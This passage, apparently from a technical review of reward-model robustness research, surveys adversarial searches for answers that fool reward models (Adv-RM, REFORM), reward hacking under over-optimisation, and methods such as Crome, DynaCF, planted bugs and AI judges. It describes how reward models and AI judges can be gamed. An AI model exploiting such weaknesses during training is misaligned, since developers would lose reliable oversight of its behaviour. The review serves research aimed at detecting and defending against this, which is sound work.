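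Training therefore pushes the adversary towards whatever the second model scores lowest, as long as the target still rates it above average. When the researchers weighted the two models equally instead of using a large λ, the success rate in their strictest test fell from 93% to 16%.

They keep only the most extreme answers and pair each with an ordinary answer that the target also scores above average. The ordinary answer automatically counts as the winner. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, retrain the reward model from scratch, and repeat. After two rounds, the attack no longer works.

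A low score from the second model is only indirect evidence that an answer is bad. To measure how good this evidence is, Bukharin and colleagues used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human values. For ordinary answers, disagreement between the two smaller models was almost uncorrelated with the gold score (−0.05). For the adversary's answers, the correlation was −0.70, so extreme disagreement tended to indicate a bad answer. But the gold model was Nemotron 70B, which they later show can itself give high scores to gibberish.

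### How people judged the results

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models and had people check a sample. Four annotators judged 50 pairs per method, without knowing which method had produced each one. They could choose the better answer or rate the two as similar in quality. Two AI judges assessed a larger set, and their verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the answers swapped places. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge rated the adversarial answer as worse, although the target reward model had scored it higher.

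| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

People had little trouble judging most of these answers. The attack on Skywork found answers that just repeated the prompt. On Nemotron 70B, it found long texts with gibberish in the middle, and on Nemotron 340B, texts without punctuation. These are very unlike ordinary chatbot replies, but a rater can see what is wrong with them without special knowledge.

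The paper doesn't report how often the four annotators agreed. With samples this small, the lower two percentages could be off by about 10 points. If a developer trained on the Nemotron 340B pairs without checking them, roughly a fifth of the labels would have no support from people.

The AI judges were less dependable. Llama 405B recognised only 24% of the failures in Nemotron 70B, and Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial answers may fool AI judges too. The two AI judges also disagreed about TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms. DeepSeek-R1 counted 56% of TextFooler's attacks on Skywork as successful, while Llama 405B counted 2% and people counted 20%.

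Retraining the reward model on adversarial pairs let the chatbot train for two to three times as many steps before its quality fell, but its best quality improved only slightly. The reward model's score on RewardBench rose from 83.3 to 84.0. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, possibly because the pairs resembled one another. The procedure needed three times as much computing as ordinary training.

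People did not rate the final chatbots. In the tests with real preference data, the researchers used the same two AI judges and Nemotron 70B. All three may have missed some failures, so it would be useful to check whether people see the same improvement.

### REFORM: letting the generator set the label

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for mistakes in both directions with a method called REFORM. To find good answers with low scores, they start with a language model trained to give preferred answers. As the model writes, REFORM picks a token from the five most likely next tokens that keeps the reward low. To find bad answers with high scores, they train a language model on the same comparisons with the labels reversed, then pick tokens that raise the reward.

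A second term in the formula is meant to keep the text fluent. In the published version for low-scoring answers, its sign is reversed, so it would favour unlikely words. If the code has the same error, this could partly explain the garbled text in some examples.

The method assumes anything the well-trained language model writes is still a good answer, and anything its reversed counterpart writes is still a bad one. The reward model has failed if it scores the new "good" answer below the original losing answer, or the new "bad" answer above the original winner. Pathmanathan and Huang apply this test to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best, then retrain the model on the corrected pairs.

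Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, rather than people, checked whether the new answers deserved their labels. They rated each answer's harmfulness on a five-point scale, from 1 for a complete refusal to 5 for full help with a harmful request. A new answer passed if it was about as harmful as the original.

This check can miss other reasons for preferring an answer. In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The original winner suggests glitter or confetti, and the loser suggests dirt, cat litter and crushed vitamin capsules. REFORM's new "preferred" answer is a long refusal full of misspelled and invented words. It scores −3.6, compared with 0.7 for the cat litter answer, and the method counts this as a reward model error. The refusal is harmless, but someone who wanted a prank might reasonably prefer either of the other answers.

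Another example is more convincing. A user asks how to attack a bank's computers, and both original answers help. The new answer is again garbled, but it tells the user not to do it. Many raters would prefer it for that reason, so the low score is probably a mistake.

After retraining, the reward models handled padded, repetitive and misspelled answers better on average, but handled capitalised harmful words slightly worse. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one data set and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine more errors.

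Pathmanathan and Huang found more high-scoring "bad" answers when they considered ten or more tokens at each step, but the text became harder to read, so they kept the limit at five tokens to avoid training on meaningless answers. They also suggest developers could ask people to judge the new answers, which would have been especially useful for the shampoo refusal.

### Reusing an earlier verdict

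Another approach avoids new judgments by starting with a comparison that raters have already made. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) use a program to change characters or words in the losing answer. The attack succeeds if the altered answer scores higher than the winner. They argue that this gives a clear test without defining what makes an answer harmful or undesirable.

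The test assumes that the program hasn't improved the losing answer. That assumption is safe if the program only scrambles letters, but some attacks substitute plausible words. Suppose the losing answer says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the winner says Canberra. Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" should raise the score, but if the altered answer then scores higher than the winner, the test records a failure. The search can take up to 512 steps and tries 256 versions at each, so it has many chances to find a real improvement.

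Tamber and colleagues also insert a random sentence from Wikipedia or a collection of web passages into the winning answer and count any increase in score as a failure. This test is more reliable because an unrelated sentence will rarely improve an answer. During training, they penalise the reward model whenever an altered answer scores higher than the original. They report that combining several kinds of attack in training reduced reward hacking and produced better chatbots.

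### Whether altered text keeps its label

Researchers who attack text classifiers have tested the assumption that a text's label still applies after an edit. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods to standard language tests. One successful attack changed "far less funny than the original" in a film review to "far smaller funny than the original". The classifier changed its label from negative to positive, but people still read the sentence as negative.

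According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled human annotators. But this figure includes examples that programs removed before any person saw them. Of every 100 film-review sentences altered by word-level attacks, programs removed 62 because they did not fool other classifiers and 16 because too many words had changed. Annotators labeled the remaining 22, and 12 of those were rejected, 8 because fewer than four out of five annotators agreed on the label and 4 because the majority chose a different label from the original.

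Across the five tasks, people rejected 53% to 71% of the word-level attacks that reached them. Some unaltered examples would also fail the test, which required four correct votes out of five. Individual annotators labeled ordinary film reviews correctly 89% of the time, so if errors are independent, about 9% of unaltered reviews would fail. The figure would be about 25% for the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The rejection rates for altered examples are much higher, so the attacks damaged many of them, but the evidence doesn't support a figure of 90%.

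Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed altered and unaltered reviews to 378 people. Participants gave the original label to 72% of the altered reviews and 89% of the unaltered ones. On reviews altered by two of the attacks, they matched the original label only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, but on reviews altered by four others they did about as well as on unaltered text. A developer could therefore choose attacks that usually preserve the label.

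Participants also recognised 60% of the altered reviews as computer-altered. This is a problem for a spammer whose message has to look natural, but it matters less for a reward model, because a rater can mark an answer down for being garbled. The reward model depends on whether she can still tell which of two answers is better.

### Over-optimised summaries that people could judge

The best evidence that people can judge strange outputs comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained a language model to write summaries that a reward model scored higher and higher. At first, people liked the summaries better. With further training, people liked them less, although the reward model's scores were still high. Eventually the scores correlated negatively with human preferences.

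This result would be hard to explain if the raters had been guessing, because random votes would bring the correlation close to zero, not below it. The raters must have had a fairly consistent reason to reject the summaries that the reward model favoured. Individual judgments were still noisy, since labellers agreed on only about 67% of ordinary comparisons.

Over-optimisation doesn't always produce obvious failures. Bukharin and colleagues trained chatbots for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Many answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting, and people judged only about 18% to 24% of the attacks successful. After Wen and colleagues trained their chatbots, people were more likely to miss the chatbots' errors. So a falling human rating is good evidence of a flaw, but a steady or rising one doesn't rule out flaws that people can't see.

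Many later studies can't add to this evidence because they didn't use human raters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual setup, in which a large gold reward model provides both the training labels and the final evaluation. This makes experiments cheap and repeatable, but a gold model scores every output, including those a person couldn't judge.

### Scores for one-word answers

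In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for some models and 256,000 for others, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

When scoring answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, one reward model gave its highest score to "freedom" (3.36) and its lowest to the code fragment ".assertFalse" (−11.43). Another code fragment, ".startswith", scored −11.00. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference of 0.43 implies that 61% of raters would prefer ".startswith" to ".assertFalse". A rater can tell the two apart but has no reason to prefer either.

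The scores can still reveal problems. The same reward model gave "homosexuals" a score of −11.31, lower than "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suspect that the model learns to mark down the names of minority groups because they often appear in training answers that were rejected for being offensive. People can recognise this as a flaw without ranking the whole vocabulary.

The researchers also compared the reward models' rankings with a human ranking from a website where visitors had cast 1.8 million votes on which of two things they "rank higher", such as sliced bread or a bike lane. On average, a reward model ordered a pair of items the same way as the human ranking about 65% of the time, and the same way as another reward model about 78% of the time (Kendall correlations of 0.29 and 0.55).

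Some of the disagreements look like errors by the reward models. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it considerably higher. Other disagreements are harder to interpret. People ranked the universe first and one reward model ranked "Sports bra" first, but many of the website's visitors may have had no settled view on how to compare such things. The visitors also weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and could skip questions. The 65% therefore reflects differences between the tasks, and perhaps visitors' lack of settled views, as well as errors by the reward models.

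A chatbot would also be unlikely to answer this prompt with ".assertFalse", no matter how the reward model scores it. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how their findings apply to ordinary training, where a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point.

### Audits that compare models

Some questions about a reward model don't require anyone to decide which answer is right. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. When scoring answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "opportunity", while Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The difference appeared even when one developer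 had trained both on the same comparisons.

People can reasonably disagree about whether love is greater than freedom. If two reward models trained on the same votes give different answers, the votes did not settle the question. Researchers traced the difference to the language models the reward models were built from, and it persisted through a surprising amount of preference training.

This also matters for Adv-RM. In some of its experiments, both reward models were built on the same language model and differed only in random settings, such as the order of the training data. They probably shared many biases, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses any bad answer that both models score highly. A second model from a different family might catch more of these answers.

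An AI judge that resists misleading cues on its own isn't necessarily good at auditing other judges, though. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) had one AI judge check another's answers to factual questions that contained a misleading cue, such as a claim about what most people believe. Kimi-K2.5 was the best at resisting majority-opinion and authority cues when it worked alone, but the worst of five at correcting another judge's errors on them. With the majority-opinion cue, the share of correct final answers reached 89% with GPT-4o as auditor, compared with 42% with DeepSeek-V3. No auditor was best for all four kinds of cue.

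*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses an opponent model to train a model that checks each reasoning step. The aim is to reduce the need for hand-labelled mistakes, which are expensive and can leave the checker unprepared for new kinds of error.

A fixed audit would be insufficient even with a perfect judge. Lamparth's proof also applies to tests that use the true reward of every answer in the audit set, because whether training helps or harms a policy can depend on the policy's starting point. Developers therefore have to keep judging new answers as the policy changes.

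### Judging a description instead of an example

Sometimes a tester can describe an input that would make an AI system fail but can't write it. Suppose a system behaves well unless a message contains a bank's secret password. A tester who doesn't know the password can't write such a message, but can describe it as "any message that contains the password".

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, proposed in *Worst-case guarantees* (2019) that an adversary could describe situations and an overseer could estimate whether the system would behave unacceptably in a situation that fits the description. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), by AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, develops this idea into a training penalty. The penalty is roughly the chance that a described situation occurs, multiplied by the chance that the system behaves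 unacceptably in it. If a situation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring and the system would fail half the time, the penalty is 0.0005. Both posts are theoretical and report no tests with raters.

Raters could easily answer some otherwise impossible questions if they were shown descriptions instead of the examples themselves. The raters who could not tell which of two proofs was sound would have no difficulty choosing between "a well-written proof with an invalid step" and "a clumsy proof in which every step is valid", because the descriptions include the fact they could not check. Descriptions also avoid the blurred images and garbled text that a search for examples can produce, much like the questions in a higher-level language that Angluin suggested.

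But a description leaves out details that might change the answer. A rater asked about "a reply that refuses a dangerous request" will probably imagine a clear and polite one, not REFORM's garbled refusal. Different raters may imagine different replies, and their answers may depend on how the description is worded. Descriptions of situations are also hypothetical, and the students who faced real mice behaved differently from those who only read about them.

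The overseer also has to predict what the system would do in situations that nobody can test the system in. Hubinger expects this to require tools for inspecting the system's internal workings. A rater can easily say that an answer with invented references is worse than one with real references. But to tell whether a reward model scores a particular answer correctly, somebody has to look up that answer's references.

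## Training comparisons whose answer is set by the edit

Developers can also label a comparison from the edit that created it. Suppose nobody available can follow a long proof, and a developer replaces one of its valid steps with an invalid one. Raters could only guess which version is better, but the developer knows because she made the change. She can record the original as the better version without asking anyone, producing a label by construction.

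These comparisons are attractive because damaging an answer usually takes much less skill than checking it. Someone who couldn't verify a proof can still spoil it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. They don't need to be sure the original was correct, since a second error will rarely repair the first. The labels also take little work to produce, so a developer can make thousands of them about flaws that raters miss. Improving an answer is harder, because somebody has to find the flaw and know how to fix it.

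### Crome

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a training method called Crome. The paper divides an answer's attributes into causal ones, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, which only tend to accompany good answers. No developer can list every spurious attribute, so Crome requires only a list of the causal ones.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, writes that list by reading a question with some example answers and naming five attributes. When the question asked for a table of two causes of global warming, it named accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Gemini then takes existing comparisons and makes the winning answer worse in one attribute, or the losing answer better in one, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. Each edited answer is paired with its original, and it counts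 as the winner if it was improved and the loser if it was made worse.

Edits have side effects, though. A clearer answer may also be longer, so the reward model could learn from the pair to reward length. Crome therefore shows the same two answers again under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If the user asked how to boil an egg, neither explanation of global warming helps, and the longer one deserves no extra credit. For a tie pair whose rewards differ by Δ, the training penalty is

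−½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]

where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), as in the Bradley–Terry model. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Most raters would have no settled preference between two replies that both miss the point, so the tie label is often reasonable. It is less reasonable if one of the replies explains how to make a weapon, because people would probably want that reply to score lower whatever the question was.

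The original comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 pairs. GPT-4 supplied the ratings, although Srivastava and colleagues call the comparisons human preferences. The table gives accuracy for reward models that are built on a 9-billion-parameter language model and compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that adds pairs made with answers to other questions.

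| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback comparisons | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, safety questions only | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench with reworded or altered text | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

Crome did slightly worse on comparisons like those it had trained on, but much better on unfamiliar ones. The gain was smaller with Bradley–Terry reward models, where Crome scored 85.5% on RewardBench and RRM scored 83.5%, and Crome did 3 points worse than RRM on the harder chat questions. When the reward models picked the best of 32 replies, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 45% of the time and the ordinary model's pick 22% of the time.

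### When the edit fails

A label set by the edit is wrong whenever the edit doesn't do what the developer intended. If Gemini doesn't know the right answer to a question, its "more accurate" version may only sound more accurate, and training on that label then rewards the kind of error that raters already miss. REFORM had a similar problem when it labeled a garbled refusal as the better answer because of which model wrote it.

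Crome checks its edits automatically, but its last filter could raise the share of wrong labels. It keeps a pair only if a reward model trained on the original comparisons gives the assigned label a probability below 80%, which focuses training on pairs that are hard for that model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edited pairs have the wrong label, and the model gives 760 of the 950 correct labels a probability of 80% or more. The filter removes those 760 pairs and keeps the other 190. The model rarely gives a wrong label such a high probability, so the filter keeps perhaps 45 of the 50. The share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 19%. Crome keeps roughly a quarter of the pairs it generates, so this could easily happen unless the earlier checks remove most failed edits.

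Random labeling mistakes can also skew a reward model. When Wu flipped half the labels in a data set, which removes all information about preferences, the correlation between the reward model's scores and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39.

Srivastava and colleagues prove that training on single-attribute edits can recover the true reward even when there are many spurious attributes. The proof assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. But making an answer clearer tends to make it longer, which is partly why the tie pairs are included, so the proof doesn't cover the problem those pairs address. Rewriting an answer twice, as RATE does, wouldn't fully solve that problem, because the side effects cancel only on average and each training pair has its own label.

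The list of attributes can also be wrong. Srivastava and colleagues give length and formatting as typical spurious attributes, yet Gemini's list of causes of quality in the global warming example included format and conciseness. Including them was probably right, since the user had asked for a table, but somebody then has to decide which attributes matter for each question. Bharadwaj and colleagues labelled added structure as a flaw, and their retrained reward models' preferences about structure then matched people's slightly less often.

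Even a perfect list of attributes and perfect edits don't show how much each attribute matters. Suppose soundness is worth 3 and politeness 1. Edited pairs show that sound beats unsound and polite beats rude, but the labels would be the same if soundness were worth 1 and politeness 3, so they don't show whether a rude, sound reply is better than a polite, unsound one. In the global warming example, Gemini gave accuracy an importance of 0.3 and conciseness 0.1, but the labels record only which version was preferred. The reward model has to learn the trade-off from ordinary comparisons, where raters may have missed that an argument was unsound.

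*Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) applies similar edits to tutors' replies to students' mistakes, starting from a human-annotated benchmark. Pairing every poor reply with every acceptable one produced 52,540 pairs, most of which the researchers discarded. Pair counts can be misleading, because 10 poor replies and 20 acceptable ones give 200 pairs but only 30 different texts.

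### DynaCF: using edits without new labels

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use edits to decide how much to trust an existing human label. They change how the winning reply is presented and measure how much its lead in reward score over the losing reply changes. If removing the headings and bold text eliminates the lead, the reward model was probably relying on formatting, so they give that comparison less weight in training.

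With the settings in the paper, the weight is

max(0.1, 1 − s)

where s is the average change in the lead, plus a penalty for each edit that reverses the preference. If the winning reply leads by 2.0, and by 1.7 and 1.8 after two different edits, the average change is 0.25 and the comparison keeps a weight of 0.75. If an edit turns a lead of 0.5 into a deficit of 0.2, the change alone reduces the weight to 0.3, and the penalty for the reversal reduces it further.

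Fixed rules make the edits, for instance by removing bullet points, repeated sentences or flattering phrases. An edited reply has to pass several checks before DynaCF uses it:

- It must not be empty or identical to the original.
- It must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original, or 75% for code and 85% for mathematics.
- In code and mathematics, it must keep every number.

If no edit passes, s is zero and the comparison keeps its full weight. This default is sensible because a failed edit provides no evidence against the rater's vote. But it also means DynaCF can't reduce the influence of a misleading feature that its rules can't remove.

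The checks compare words rather than meaning, and they don't require chat and safety replies to keep their numbers. An edit that shortened a reply about a medicine could therefore remove the maximum dose and still pass. The reward model's score should then fall, but DynaCF would treat the drop as a sign that the model relies on presentation. The damage would be limited, because the comparison would lose some of its weight but keep the rater's label. In Crome, a failed edit adds a false label to the data.

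Liu and colleagues compared these two uses of edits directly. A reward model with 4 billion parameters averaged 74.9% across three tests when trained with DynaCF, and about 71.9% with ordinary training. When they added training pairs in which the edited reply was labeled the winner, the DynaCF average fell to 74.4%, and to 73.8% when those pairs were given more weight. The differences are small, and these rule-based edits were meant to preserve quality, so the result doesn't show that training on deliberately damaged answers would fail.

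The timing of the check also mattered. On RM-Bench, one of the tests, DynaCF raised accuracy from 69.0% to 73.1% when it recalculated the weights throughout training. Weights calculated only before training lowered accuracy to 66.4%, probably because the reward model had not yet learned which features to rely on.

### Bugs that people plant

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used human edits to train CriticGPT, a model that reviews code. Raters had to choose the best of several reviews, but they often didn't know what was wrong with the code. The researchers therefore paid contractors to add subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and were asked to check that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then compared reviews of the altered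 program.

A planted bug makes it easier to judge which review is better, though it doesn't determine the answer. A contractor who planted a bug can see at once whether a review mentions it, whereas deciding whether a review covers every serious problem requires a full understanding of the program. Raters agreed much more often about whether a review included the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive. They also agreed more often about which review was better overall when they had a description of a planted bug. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests, which McAleese and colleagues attribute to less consistent ratings.

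The people who planted the bugs knew what they were, but other contractors had trouble finding them. These contractors had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but found far fewer of the planted bugs than the AI critics did.

The planted bugs were more severe and harder to find than the natural bugs that raters had caught in ChatGPT's code during normal work. Because the comparison included only natural bugs that had been noticed, it can't show how planted bugs differ from the ones raters miss. CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

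McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers of all kinds that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, raters who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who judged flawless-rated answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The difference suggests that CriticGPT found real errors, but the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and some raters may have accepted a persuasive critique that was wrong.

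A harder experiment used pairs of solutions to competition programming problems, with a set of tests determining which solution was correct. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running the code. An early version of the critic didn't significantly help them. The proposal most needs to handle errors like these, which occurred naturally and which people found hard to detect.

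### Later work on planted bugs

Since then, researchers have mostly had AI systems plant the bugs and used software tests to confirm them. *SWE-Hub* (2026) describes a "realism gap" in simple versions of this method. The planted change tends to be close to the failing test, and the task description often reveals the cause. SWE-Hub has one AI agent create faults that involve several parts of a program and another describe only the symptoms, as a user would.

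*BugPilot* (2025) collects bugs that an AI agent introduces by accident. It asks the agent to add a feature to a program and keeps the result if the change breaks an existing test. These bugs were harder for three models to fix than bugs an agent introduced on purpose. *BugPilot* argues that accidental bugs are more likely to resemble natural ones. That is plausible, but the fact that they are harder to fix isn't evidence for it.

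In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one agent earns rewards for planting valid bugs of suitable difficulty, and another learns to fix them. Failed repairs become new bugs, so the collection increasingly reflects the agent's own mistakes. In all three projects, a program's tests replace the rater, so a flaw that no test detects can't produce a label.

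*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that a model reviews every proposed code change at OpenAI and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, says that deployment revealed complications that did not show up on fixed benchmarks. Developers' reactions help find false alarms, but they can't reveal bugs that both the model and the developer overlooked.

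### Pairs from contrasting prompts

Developers can also create a better and a worse answer without editing either one. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) gave a language model the same conversation twice, once with a note asking for a harmless response and once with a note asking for a harmful one. They automatically labeled the reply to the harmless note as the better one. They kept the two notes as similar as possible so that the replies would differ mainly in how harmful they were.

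Contrasting prompts produce clearer differences between replies than using the same prompt twice. In one example, two replies to an ordinary prompt both helped a user insult someone, yet an AI judge rated one considerably better. With contrasting prompts, one reply advised against the insult and the other encouraged it. The method avoids pairs that are too similar to compare, but it provides little information about close cases.

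People compared the resulting chatbots on an eight-point scale, where 4.5 means no preference. When a 7-billion-parameter model generated the pairs, contrasting prompts beat labels from an AI judge, scoring 5.6 for harmlessness and 5.9 for helpfulness. When a 30-billion-parameter model generated them, the scores were only 4.7 and 4.5.

The reward models did less well when Yang and colleagues tested them on 2,000 human comparisons. With the larger generator, the harmlessness model matched people's choices 56% of the time and the helpfulness model 67%, where guessing would give 50%. Training on pairs with an obvious contrast can apparently improve a chatbot without teaching the reward model how people choose between ordinary replies.

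Even when two answers contrast well in one attribute, the preferred answer can also be poor in others. The paper presents a long answer about Thomas Edison as clearly better than shorter ones, but the long answer falsely lists the video camera among his inventions. A reward model trained on such pairs might reward detail whether or not it is correct.

Labelling pairs by prompt had less of an advantage over labelling them with a language model when that model was more capable. Yang and colleagues kept the pairs from contrasting prompts but had the language model label them afresh. With the smaller model, GPT-4 preferred the chatbot trained on the original labels in 86% of harmlessness comparisons. With the larger model, it preferred that chatbot in only 55%, and for story outlines it preferred the chatbot trained on the new labels. Current models are far more capable than either. Many also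 refuse to write harmful replies, so a developer who asked one for a harmful version might get two similar refusals and label one of them the winner.

### Labels from an AI judge

An AI judge can label any pair, but it has to meet the same four conditions as a human rater. Recent studies find that AI judges agree well with people on narrow questions and less well on broad ones. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to grade answers to factual questions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether a reply violated a specific rule. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with experts who judged interface design.

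| Question | Kappa between judge and people | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the factual answer correct? | 0.82 to 0.88 | Not given |
| Does the reply violate this rule? | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Is the design recommendation good? | 0.48 (GPT-5.4), 0.59 (GPT-5.5) | 0.72 |

The tasks and judges differ, so the table can't isolate the effect of a narrower question. It suggests that AI judges are close to human reliability when the criterion is explicit, but agreement doesn't make either an AI judge or a human rater right.

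Adding more AI judges may not help much. *LLMAdBench* (2026) studied people's preferences about advertising in chatbot replies. A majority vote of eight AI judges matched people's choices less well than a single 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences. The paper concludes that extra judges don't necessarily provide independent measurements.

An AI judge may also reproduce the views of particular people. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared three open models with the crowdworkers and experts who had labelled MultiPref. All three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, possibly because developers often train open models on crowdworkers' preferences, though the researchers didn't test this. The judges also reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of items when the two replies swapped places. Some of Wu's model judges accepted a false account of which reply they had chosen.

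*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reduces the effect of such errors by asking AI judges narrow questions, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is complete. Fixed rules then turn the verdicts into a preference. Replacing the judge left 91.7% of preferences unchanged and reversed 1.2%. The labels are therefore fairly stable, but they depend on which criterion the designer puts first.

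Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) found in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* that a reward model trained on 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash did worse than one trained on 45,000 human labels, and that combining the two sets didn't beat the human labels alone. They then gave each comparison its own weight, calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the trained model's errors on a small, high-quality target set, and adjusted the weights to reduce those errors. With these weights, the combined data gave the best results.

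Synthetic labels can add useful information if a developer has good data to tune them against. But if people labelled that data and couldn't check the answers, tuning would favour synthetic labels that repeated their mistakes. A test set labelled by the same people wouldn't expose the problem.

### What people still have to judge

The designs differ in how much of the rater's job they remove.

| Design | What sets the label | What validates it | Conditions that raters no longer have to meet |
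|---|---|---|---|
| Crome | The intended effect of an edit | Automatic checks and a filter | All four for edited pairs, but Gemini decides what matters |
| DynaCF | The original human vote | Token overlap and preserved numbers | None, but votes that seem to depend on presentation count for less |
| Planted bugs with reviews | A person who knows the bug | The bug's description | Being able to find the flaw unaided |
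| Planted bugs with tests | A change that breaks the program | Software tests | All four, if the tests cover what people want |
| Contrasting prompts | The request behind each reply | Usually nothing for each pair | All four for generated pairs, but the prompt's author decides what matters |
| AI judge | The judge's verdict | Agreement with people on a sample | All four outside the sample, but the judge has to meet them |

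The third condition, having a preference to report, is the hardest to remove. A planted bug has an obvious label because everyone wants code that works, but people may disagree or have no view about an edit that adds jargon or agreement with the user. The developer then has to decide whether the edit made the answer worse, and her own preference may be as unsettled as a rater's.

Saying that accuracy matters is probably easier than finding the inaccurate sentence in a long answer. But to write a useful list of what matters in an answer, people also have to decide when formatting helps and how much accuracy to give up for brevity, and nobody appears to have measured how consistently they answer such questions. The best evidence on checking samples comes from McAleese and colleagues, whose raters agreed more often once they knew which bug to look for. Someone checking an edit has a similar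 advantage if she knows what the editor meant to change, but she still has to notice unintended changes.

If planted flaws teach a reward model to recognise errors that raters can't see, the same raters won't notice in the final evaluation that the resulting chatbot makes fewer of them. A developer could plant new flaws of a kind left out of training and measure how often the reward model marks them down. She would know the right answers, but she could test only for flaws that somebody had thought to plant.
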